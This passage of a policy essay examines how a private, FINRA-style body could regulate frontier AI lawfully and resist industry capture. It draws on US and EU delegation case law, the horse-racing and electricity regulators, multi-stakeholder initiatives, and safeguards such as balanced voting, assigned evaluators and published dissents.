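- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

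All of these proposals give the main role to government, with no industry-funded regulator in between. November's elections probably improved their chances. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, but they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If everyone voted, overriding a Trump veto would take at least 31 House members and 11 senators in addition to the Democrats. Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in December on what a law should contain or whether it should override the states.

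The administration could start a FINRA-style body without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and shield them from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from developers that followed the body's standards, which would give companies that sell a lot to the government a strong reason to join. But without a statute, the White House would choose the terms, and a developer that didn't need federal customers could still stay out.

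## How much power may a government give to a private body?

Congress could require every frontier developer to join a private regulator, but it couldn't give that regulator unlimited power. American courts let a private organisation use government power only while a public agency stays in charge. EU courts set a similar limit and also treat harmonised standards as law that people have a right to read.

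### Coal producers who set their rivals' hours

A 1935 law let the biggest coal producers limit how long their competitors' miners could work. Once the producers of more than two thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every other producer in the scheme had to accept those limits. A heavy tax on producers outside the scheme made it hard to stay out. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power over unwilling companies to private parties whose interests might conflict with theirs.

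In 1937, Congress passed a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld it in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940). The producers still had a financial interest in the prices, but they no longer made the final decision.

Lawyers call the resulting rule the private nondelegation doctrine. Under the modern test, which Judge Duncan (2026) states in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, a private body that uses government power must be subordinate to an agency that supervises it and has real authority to approve, reject or modify what it does.

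### Expelling a broker: Alpine v. FINRA

FINRA tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track proceeding. Because brokers generally have to belong to FINRA, expulsion would have put Alpine out of the securities business. Alpine sued, but a district court denied it relief. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024), the judge reasoned that FINRA was properly subordinate to the SEC because the SEC could review every FINRA decision.

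In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, partly disagreed. It held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits or Alpine's deadline to seek review had passed, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024) explains. The timing mattered because a broker that has to close during its appeal will lose its customers and won't get them back by winning.

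The ruling was only a preliminary decision that Alpine would probably win on this point, and the court let FINRA's proceeding continue. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that the judges, who split two to one, did not decide Alpine's main constitutional challenges.

### Estimating a subsidy: FCC v. Consumers' Research

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit runs the fund and estimates how much money the fund will need each quarter, which largely determines what the companies pay. The nonprofit is a multi-stakeholder body, with representatives of telecoms companies, schools, libraries and low-income consumers on its board.

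The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three in June 2025. *Off to the Races* (2026), an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that the Court accepted the private body's role because the nonprofit only advised the FCC, which remained in control. That reasoning supports a committee that sends estimates or draft tests to an agency, but it gives less support to one that searches premises and imposes fines.

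### Policing horse racing

In 2020, Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to oversee the Authority, but it had to approve any proposed rule consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view.

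The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in November 2022 that this put the private body above the agency. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, using wording from the law on the SEC and bodies like FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law have upheld its rulemaking system. The Authority still writes the first drafts, but the Fifth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Duncan, held that this had never been the problem.

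The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can open investigations, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, fine people and sue them. A judge at the FTC, and then the FTC itself, can review a penalty from scratch, but the penalty takes effect in the meantime unless one of them suspends it.

One of Duncan's examples is a vet who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The vet had bought it long before the ban and forgotten about it. Private investigators searched the trailer two weeks after the ban began, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The FTC's judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

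In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that this enforcement system is unconstitutional. Duncan's main reason was that the FTC's review comes only after the Authority has searched, charged and punished someone, and may never come if the accused settles. He compared the Authority to car enthusiasts who stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the police could cancel the tickets later, the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the speed limit.

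The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can control enforcement by writing rules about it. On this view, the FTC could require its own consent before any search, so the Authority is subordinate even if the FTC has not yet imposed that requirement. The courts therefore disagree partly over whether an agency must approve enforcement decisions or only needs the power to take control of them.

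The Fifth Circuit's reasoning doesn't necessarily make FINRA unlawful. FBT Gibbons points out that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, and that the FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. An AI body with a supervisor as strong as the SEC would have a better chance in either court.

The racing law remained in effect in most of the country in July 2026 because the Fifth Circuit had suspended its own ruling. The Eighth Circuit had upheld the law in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider after Consumers' Research. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported in June that the Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled. In May, the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The government responded on 28 August. Its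 *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC, which is close to what the 1940 coal decision allowed.

### Four powers an AI body might want

If Congress chartered a private AI testing body under the Commerce Department, the body could publish a voluntary test without constitutional difficulty, because developers could ignore it. But if a law required developers to pass whichever version the body had published most recently, the body would be writing binding rules, and Commerce would need the power to approve or change each version.

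Certifying a model is harder to classify, because a certificate's legal importance depends on whether a developer needs one to sell the model. If a certificate only helps the developer win customers, the body does much the same work as a private product tester. But refusing a certificate amounts to a ban if nobody may sell a model without one. Commerce would then need the power to reverse a refusal, and it should probably approve the criteria as well.

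The disagreement over horse racing would also apply to fines. Suppose the body searches a developer's records, finds that the developer hid a failed test and fines it $10 million. The Sixth Circuit would probably accept this if Commerce could review the fine and write rules to control the investigation. The Fifth Circuit might well reject it even if the developer didn't have to pay until Commerce had reviewed the fine, because the body would have decided by itself to investigate and bring the charge. A safer design would have the body hand its evidence to Commerce, which would decide whether to open a case and what penalty to impose.

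Of the four, blocking a release is the most like expelling a broker. A startup with one product could run out of money while it waited for an appeal, so Alpine suggests that Commerce should review the decision before it takes effect. But if the developer can release the model during the review, the public bears the risk, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Congress could let Commerce order a short pause when the body advises it, and require Commerce to make a final decision within ten days, so that the order comes from the government from the start.

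California's law avoids most of this problem because its evaluators can't fine a developer or block a model. The doctrine also mainly limits what Congress can delegate, so a challenge to a California body would depend more on the state's constitution.

### What European officials may delegate

The European rule on delegation comes from a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme under which steelmakers shared the cost of imported scrap. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The court said that officials could delegate clearly defined executive tasks and supervise how a body performed them, but not wide discretion to choose between competing policy aims, because that would shift responsibility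 to people to whom the treaty had not given it.

The court later applied the Meroni doctrine more flexibly to public agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) in emergencies, because the legislation set detailed conditions and courts could review the bans. The court might not be as flexible with a private committee.

A standard for the strength of a crane hook fits the Meroni doctrine fairly well, since engineers can test the hook against a safety aim lawmakers have already chosen. A standard for hiring tools may have to balance accuracy, cost and equal treatment, which looks much more like the discretion the court refused to let officials delegate. The AI Act puts both kinds of question through the same process. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) found that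 the Commission's first draft took much of its wording from a 2008 framework for product safety law, although the draft also aimed to protect fundamental rights.

The Commission can reply that harmonised standards are optional and that it checks each one before it takes legal effect. The second argument depends on how thorough the check is. If officials confirm that a standard has a section on bias but don't ask whether the gap it tolerates is acceptable, the drafting committee has in practice decided how large a gap to allow. The Commission could reduce the problem by stating in its formal request how large a gap it would accept, or at least which factors the committee must weigh.

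### When a private standard becomes law

In James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt (2016), the Court of Justice had to decide the legal status of a harmonised standard. A builder had laid stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder said the stone did not meet a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice for help in interpreting that standard.

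The Court of Justice agreed to interpret the standard because it formed part of EU law. A private organisation had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published the reference that gave it legal effect. The court also held that an Irish judge deciding a contract dispute did not have to presume that a product that met the standard was fit for use.

This is fairly good news for a job applicant whom a hiring tool has rejected. A national court could ask the Court of Justice what a vague phrase in the AI standard means, instead of leaving its meaning to the committee or the company. Complying with the standard probably wouldn't protect the company from a claim under separate discrimination law. But James Elliott was a contract case, and it didn't decide that question or whether a court could strike out a clause in the standard that tolerated too much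 discrimination.

The applicant would first need to read the standard. Two nonprofits asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused in order to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. In Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission (2024), the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards are part of EU law.

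A parent can use a toy standard to check whether a toy meets the law, and the rejected applicant has at least as strong a reason to see how large an age gap the law allows. The 2024 ruling gives her a good claim to the finished text, but it doesn't directly give her the minutes or the names of the people who argued for the limit, which remain in dispute at JTC 21. Free access may reduce the standards organisations' sales somewhat. If companies make up the lost income, industry could gain more influence over the next edition.

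### Does supervision remove the point of a private body?

The Cato Institute argues that these legal limits create a dilemma for a FINRA for AI. Loose supervision by the agency would let a private organisation use public power without enough accountability, while close supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that Congress hoped to avoid.

Requiring an agency to approve compulsory tests would cause a fairly small delay. The FTC has 60 days from publication to decide on a proposed racing rule. If a private AI body proposed a new compulsory test every three months and its agency took 60 days each time, each test would be about two months old when it took effect and five months old when the next one replaced it. This is a drawback because scores can change a lot in five months, but the process would still be much faster than ISO's, which takes at least 18 months. Voluntary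 tests wouldn't have to wait for approval.

Requiring penalties to be approved in advance would burden the racing authority far more than it would an AI body. In June 2026, Duncan counted 3,307 enforcement rulings on the Authority's website, or about 70 a month since its first programme began in July 2022. The FTC would need a large staff to approve each ruling in advance. An AI body with a dozen members might propose only a few penalties a year, so the agency overseeing it could review every one.

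Cato has a stronger argument about expertise, though a supervised private body would keep its own experts. The agency would have to hire some too, but checking a test takes fewer people than inventing and running it, so ten government engineers might reasonably oversee a hundred private ones. They would still be expensive, and an agency that couldn't afford them would slow the body down without improving its decisions.

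Cato's own suggestions seem to ease this dilemma. Public agencies would control only the decisions that punish or exclude a developer. For minor faults, a private body could issue a provisional certificate and give the developer a fixed time to fix them. Cato also wants Congress to set deadlines for the agency's reviews and decide in advance whether a developer can release a model with interim safeguards while it appeals. Supervision would then mostly slow the decisions that can ruin a company, which are the ones that most need review.

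### Lawful bodies that people may still distrust

Law and legitimacy overlap most on the need for a public authority that can overrule the private body. Without one, the body will probably fail in court, and the people it governs will have good reason to question its right to govern them. But a judge applying the nondelegation doctrine asks whether an agency has control, and pays much less attention to how well the agency uses it. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq's dealers kept spreads wide even though the SEC had strong legal powers over the NASD.

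Courts also worry less about self-interest than Carter Coal might suggest. The horsemen argued separately that the racing law violated due process by letting people with financial interests regulate their competitors. The trial court found no proof that the Authority's directors had such interests, and the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim. A court might step in if a conflict of interest were flagrant, but the nondelegation doctrine doesn't require a balance rule, published minutes or a seat for the public.

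The law can discourage public appointments. The Fifth Circuit treated the Authority as private under a test that depends partly on who appoints the directors, so the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers did not apply to them. Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that whether the rules apply should depend on the power a body holds, not its label. If the government appoints most of an AI body's board, a court may treat the body as part of the government. That could weaken the board members' protection from dismissal, as happened at the PCAOB in 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down its members' strongest protection.

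A body can also do useful work and still be unlawful. HISA, the racing authority, reports a meaningful year-on-year fall in racing deaths. This is HISA's own account and doesn't show that its rules caused the fall, but such results give a body output legitimacy. One appeals court nonetheless considers HISA's enforcement unconstitutional.

Even if the Supreme Court upholds the law, many trainers may still distrust the Authority. FBT Gibbons says that much of the industry's frustration comes from believing that enforcement is uneven or unfair. When a trainer contests a doping charge, the Authority and the contractor that brings its doping charges jointly choose the arbitrator. Critics also say that the trainer has little chance to obtain evidence from the other side. The Authority could let trainers help choose the arbitrator without a court order.

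## Which rules protect such a body, and what do they cost?

The US Constitution doesn't require an AI body to balance its seats or publish its minutes, so whoever writes the charter has to decide whether to require either. Bodies in other fields have tried most of the available safeguards. No safeguard blocks every route to capture, and several are expensive or interfere with one another.

### Forty initiatives with companies and campaigners on their boards

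MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, spent a decade studying international initiatives in which companies and civil society groups set standards together, on issues such as child labour, palm oil and online privacy. Its *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) compares 40 of them. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies. They concluded that the initiatives were useful for learning and building trust, but had failed to protect people from abuse by companies.

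Among the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% included both industry and civil society. Only 13% included anyone from the affected populations, such as farm workers or people living near a mine. The rules required a majority or consensus, so civil society groups usually needed companies' support to pass a reform. Long procedures also used up these groups' limited time and money.

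Enforcement was often weak too. Most of the initiatives did not require unannounced inspections. Eighteen could discipline members, but only 11 of those published a list of members they had suspended or expelled.

According to MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-For-Purpose Datasets*, the study's comparative data came from policies and public materials, and only 21 of the 40 initiatives responded to an invitation to review them. An initiative may do more or less than its written rules require. Of the 20 oldest initiatives, only five had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect in the previous five years. This is a serious failing, but it doesn't show whether the other 15 did any good. Most of the 40 also had no government charter and relied on companies to join voluntarily, so the findings apply better to a voluntary AI code than to a body like FINRA, which brokers can't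 leave.

Bennett Freeman, who helped found or govern four of the initiatives, defended them in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He argued that they were meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and that it is hard to demonstrate abuses that never happened. He also admitted flaws in all four, including the lack of trade unions on the board of an initiative for factory workers. He and MSI Integrity agree that such bodies need public regulation alongside them.

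Mueller and Yoo are more hopeful about private standards because they think better design can keep capture manageable. They note that public agencies have the same problem, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They also expect some protection from disagreements among chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build applications. Companies that moved to a more lenient standards body would risk a public backlash and stricter regulation.

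Mueller and Yoo's remedies include stipends for poorer participants, conflict-of-interest rules, and a requirement for consensus within each group of members rather than across all participants. They also want governments to maintain a credible threat of regulation, and they cite an economic study of corporate environmental policy that supports this idea. But they don't test all these remedies together. One of their examples is ICANN, whose elaborate structure has kept it running despite complaints about the registries' influence. Its survival is fairly weak evidence against capture, since an industry has good reason to keep a captured body running.

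### How the electricity industry writes rules that bind it

The US electricity industry shows what happens when the threat of regulation has legal force. In 1968 utilities voluntarily formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write rules for keeping the grid running. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, explain that self-regulation was plausible at the time because the utilities were regulated monopolies that could charge customers for reliability improvements and earn a return on the money. The utilities also had reason to watch their neighbours, because one utility's failure could black out a whole region.

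These incentives weakened in the 1990s as competition spread through the industry. Bills for compulsory rules had been drafted by 1998, but Congress did not pass one until 2005. Two years earlier, the north-east had suffered a blackout that First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, call the worst in US history. In July 2006, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) granted NERC's application to be certified as the national reliability body.

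The industry still drafts and votes on the standards, but the standards bind companies only if FERC approves them. FERC asks whether a standard is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". Mondaq's *One Year Later, FERC/NERC Jurisdictional Conflicts Continue to Simmer* explains that FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise and must send back a standard it dislikes rather than rewrite it. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject or to change its own procedures, according to Mondaq's *FERC Confirms That NERC Must Comply With Its Directives Regarding Reliability Standards*.

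For several years, companies could override this public backstop by voting in NERC's ballots to reject a standard that FERC had ordered. FERC noted that NERC's board then had no recourse except to let the process start again, and in March 2010 FERC told NERC to change its procedures. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article by a lawyer who has represented utilities, reports that FERC had also found that NERC ignored some of its directives and carried out others too slowly.

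NERC's board later had special authority to finish a standard that FERC had ordered but the voters would not approve. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) reports that the board didn't use this authority for more than a decade, then used it twice in 2024. One standard covered whether solar farms and similar generators stay connected during a disturbance, and the other covered how generators perform in cold weather. In 2021, a winter storm had caused blackouts across Texas and nearby states, and the Texas comptroller's office put the death toll at 210 or more. NERC had revised other winter standards since the storm, and some voters may have had sound technical objections to the new one. But a process that can't agree on such a rule three years after a disaster is too slow, whether or not anyone captured it.

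NERC largely accepts the complaint about speed. Its 2023 procedural changes saved only a modest amount of time, and more proposals that experts had already reviewed ended up in the longer of its two comment procedures. Membership of the group that votes on standards also fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and only a small share of eligible companies belong to it. NERC's board set up another task force, which was due to recommend larger changes in February 2026.

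Macey and colleagues make the more basic objection that NERC favours established companies and traditional power plants, and has done too little to promote batteries, flexible demand and other ways of running a grid on renewable energy. They want more direct government oversight. NERC would presumably reply that closing traditional plants rapidly is itself a risk, as its 2025 paper suggests. The dispute is partly about what reliability requires, so it doesn't prove capture, but the companies that vote on those requirements own many of the traditional plants.

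NERC is a good model for an AI body in one respect, because FERC, the public agency that oversees it, can demand a rule that the industry hasn't offered. An AI agency should probably also be able to write the rule itself when the private body misses a deadline, which FERC can't do. AI developers have less incentive to regulate themselves than the old utilities did. A blackout caused by one utility hurts its neighbours, but an AI developer may lose very little when a rival's model helps a criminal.

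### Seats, votes and the people who fill them

American policy already favours balance rules, but they are fairly weak. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to use private consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The 2016 version of this policy, *Revised Circular A-119*, lists openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus as the features of a suitable standards body. Balance means involving a broad range of parties, "with no single interest dominating the decision-making", but the circular sets no maximum share of seats. Under the circular, agencies should consider whether fees and other barriers keep out small firms and public interest groups, and they may decline a standard that would not serve their purpose.

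Balance can also affect a body's antitrust liability. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit by NSS, a company that tests security software, against AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for such tests. Under a 2004 law, courts must weigh the effects of a standards body's conduct before condemning it under antitrust law, but the law defines such a body partly by its balance of interests. The Justice Department argued in 2019 that the court should not dismiss NSS's claims before it knew whether AMTSO met this definition. An AI testing body controlled by the companies it tests could face the same question.

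The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 goes further for groups that advise federal agencies. It requires their membership to be fairly balanced in its points of view, opens most of their meetings to the public, and makes them keep minutes. Courts have disagreed over whether judges can decide what counts as fair balance. The act covers only advice, so if a private body made its own decisions, Congress would have to write similar duties into its charter.

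NERC uses a more exact rule, which divides voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small electricity users, and limits each segment's weight by formula. This is a strong defence against packing. If the steel companies' 230 recruits had all joined one segment of a body like this, they could have changed only that segment's share of the result.

But how the segments are defined matters as much as the limits on their votes. Only two of NERC's ten segments represent electricity users, and both are chronically short of voters. Four of the ten have never reached their full voting weight. An AI body could have the same problem if it gave one segment each to model developers, cloud providers, chip makers, application companies and the public. No segment would have more than a fifth of the votes, but the four company segments together would have four fifths.

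Mueller and Yoo's proposal for consensus within each group would protect the public segment better than a two-thirds rule. Suppose three members of a committee of 20 represent civil society. Under a two-thirds rule, the other 17 can ignore them. If every group has to agree, those three can stop a rule that would harm the people they represent. But the companies get the same power, even with only two seats, so group consensus would suit an AI safety body only if an agency could step in after a deadlock.

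A public majority on the board deals with the companies' votes more directly. Its effect is hard to isolate because the NASD got its public majority in 1996 along with professional hearing officers and new trading rules. MSI Integrity's findings suggest that a few outside seats do little if reform still needs industry's consent. Public directors also depend on others for technical facts, so they need staff who can check what companies tell them. As with a FINRA-style AI body, several officials should share the power to appoint these directors.

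Paying civil society experts addresses a different problem, which is that they stop attending. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a seat, three experts would cost $1.8 million over a three-year project, a small sum for a standard that could affect millions of people. MSI Integrity documented the shortage of money but did not test whether paying experts changes decisions. The payer also gains some influence over who speaks for the public. An independent fund could reduce that influence by making each grant for a whole project, so that an expert who annoyed the government or a company would not lose the money halfway through.

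### Money, access and evaluators

Funding rules stop an industry from threatening a body's budget the way the auditors' trade association did when it refused to pay for reviews of auditors' independence. The strictest version, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, would keep industry money away from the people who define the standard. A compulsory levy is weaker but more practical. Under either rule, someone still sets the budget, and a legislature can underfund a body just as a trade association can.

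Guaranteed access to models stops developers from controlling what evaluators see. MSI Integrity's findings on inspections suggest that the guarantee should cover visits at short notice as well as scheduled tests. The main drawback is the security risk. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Evaluators could run their tests on each developer's computers, so that no single theft would expose every model. But the developer might then be able to watch the tests and learn the questions.

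The best evidence for assigning evaluators comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the organisers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories then cut their pollution.

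The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show what random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking the smoke from a chimney is also easier than settling whether a model would deceive its developer. Still, an AI body could copy all the changes fairly cheaply by drawing evaluators at random from those qualified for the type of model, paying them from a levy and having a second team repeat one test in ten.

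Limits on moving to industry reduce the risk that an evaluator will go easy on a future employer or take secrets there, as PCAOB staff took inspection lists to KPMG. A waiting period costs money if the body has to pay people during it. If six evaluators left each year, each earning the $1 million that Thomas estimates for a good AI engineer, six months' pay for all of them would cost $3 million a year. Without that pay, fewer people would take the job. Nguyen and colleagues also propose making evaluation a more attractive career, partly by offering scholarships to students who agree to work in it. That might do more in the long run than a ban, because people with good prospects as evaluators have less reason to please a developer.

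### Records, appeals and renewal

Published votes and dissents make it harder to hide a veto. If the minutes showed that a committee dropped a strict limit after four companies objected, journalists and legislators could ask why. A written dissent also helps a public agency, which may lack the staff to find a flaw but can investigate one that an expert has described. Because ICANN's records were missing, even the arbitrators had to guess at its reasons.

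Publishing votes has a less obvious drawback, because it lets employers check that their delegates voted as instructed. Mueller and Yoo cite a Wall Street Journal report that when a Huawei candidate ran in a leadership election at 3GPP, a mobile phone standards body, other Chinese companies' representatives were expected to bring back proof of how they had voted. A body could publish votes on standards, where the public needs to know who supported what, and keep elections for chairs secret. Some members may still speak less frankly if their words will be public, so the minutes could record positions and reasons without transcribing discussions.

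An appeal can expose improper conduct that the rest of a body has missed or tolerated, but it helps only those who can afford to bring one. MSI Integrity found that 27 of its 40 initiatives had a complaints procedure, but only six offered complainants any help, such as an adviser. OMB's circular requires only an impartial way to handle "procedural appeals", which would allow a complaint that a committee ignored a comment but not necessarily one that its safety limit was wrong. An AI body could let an independent panel examine the evidence for a limit and send the decision back to the committee if that evidence is weak. The panel shouldn't choose a new limit itself, because that would give companies a reason to capture the panel too.

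An expiry date makes a body defend its record before it can continue. Advisory committees under the 1972 act generally lapse after two years unless the government renews them. NERC has no fixed expiry date but has still had to account for its performance. In its three-year assessment, with data up to May 2009, NERC analysed how long its standards had taken and how its members had voted, and published outsiders' criticisms with its replies. Such a review gives the public much of the benefit of a renewal debate.

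An expiry date would add a real threat, but companies could lobby for a weaker charter at each renewal. If the body lapsed while legislators argued, developers might face no rules. A five-year charter would give staff more security than a two-year one. The law could also keep existing standards in force under a public agency until Congress acted.

The table gives the most relevant evidence for each safeguard and its main cost.

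| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money for those who define the standard | Threats to cut the budget | Auditors' trade association refused to fund reviews | Other funders gain influence |
| Public majority, appointed from outside | Control through board votes | NASD improved after 1996, but other rules changed too | Less technical knowledge |
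| Balance rules | Packing a vote | The plastic conduit vote; NERC's segments | Disputes over categories, and empty seats |
| Pay for civil society experts | Wearing out opponents | MSI Integrity found that a lack of money limited them | About $200,000 a seat each year |
| Guaranteed model access | Withholding information | The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing | Risk of leaks and spying |
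| Assigned evaluators | Shopping for a lenient test | The Gujarat trial | Evaluators may lack the right expertise |
| Limits on moving to industry | Favours and leaks | Inspection lists reached KPMG | Fewer recruits, or paid leave |
| Published votes and dissents | Hidden vetoes | ICANN's missing records | Employers can police delegates |
| Appeals | Ignoring objections | Namecheap obtained documents and a new vote | Delay and legal fees |
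| Expiry and renewal | Surviving on a poor record | Indirect, from NERC's performance review | Lobbying at each renewal |
| Public backstop | Blocking a needed rule | NERC's board completed two overdue standards | Needs expert officials, who may have their own aims |

### When one safeguard weakens another

Openness rules conflict with the secrecy that tests need. If an AI body publishes every question, developers can train their models to answer them, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the test is fair or the limit too loose. Publishing questions after they are retired solves part of this problem. If the body had 1,000 questions and replaced 200 of them every three months, outsiders could see the whole original test within 15 months. The body would have to write 800 new questions a year, and it couldn't publish those that would teach someone to make a weapon. For these,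 a few outsiders with security clearances could inspect the test and publish their opinion of it.

Independence conflicts with expertise because many of the people who understand frontier models best work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. OMB's circular suggests a way to divide the work, because it says that mainly empirical methods of measurement usually need less scrutiny than standards that depend on less objective factors. Company engineers could therefore vote on how to measure the gap between age groups in a hiring test, while members with no financial stake decide how large a gap to allow.

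Despite this division, engineers could choose a sample of applicants in which the gap happens to be small, and even the strictest limit would then catch very little. The members who set the limit would need their own statistician to notice this. But finding one is much easier than assembling a committee of AI experts who have never worked for an AI company.

Speed is harder to reconcile with the other safeguards. Mueller and Yoo point out that short comment periods shut out people with few resources, and that majority votes can leave the minority feeling ignored. They also argue that beyond a certain number, more participants add little legitimacy and a lot of delay. Moving too early is also risky, because a standard that gets ahead of the science may give only an illusion of safety. An AI body could use an urgent test for six months, label it provisional and hold the full consultation during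 that time. If the body did not confirm the test within six months, the test would lapse or the supervising agency would decide whether to keep it.

Appeals need deadlines for the same reason. Namecheap's case took nearly three years. A body that updated its test every three months would have replaced the test about 11 times in that period. A panel that ruled within 30 days would be far more useful, even if it had to work from written evidence. If a model appeared dangerous, the agency could keep it off the market for those 30 days. If the certificate were voluntary, the developer could release the model during the appeal, as long as it told customers the model had not passed.
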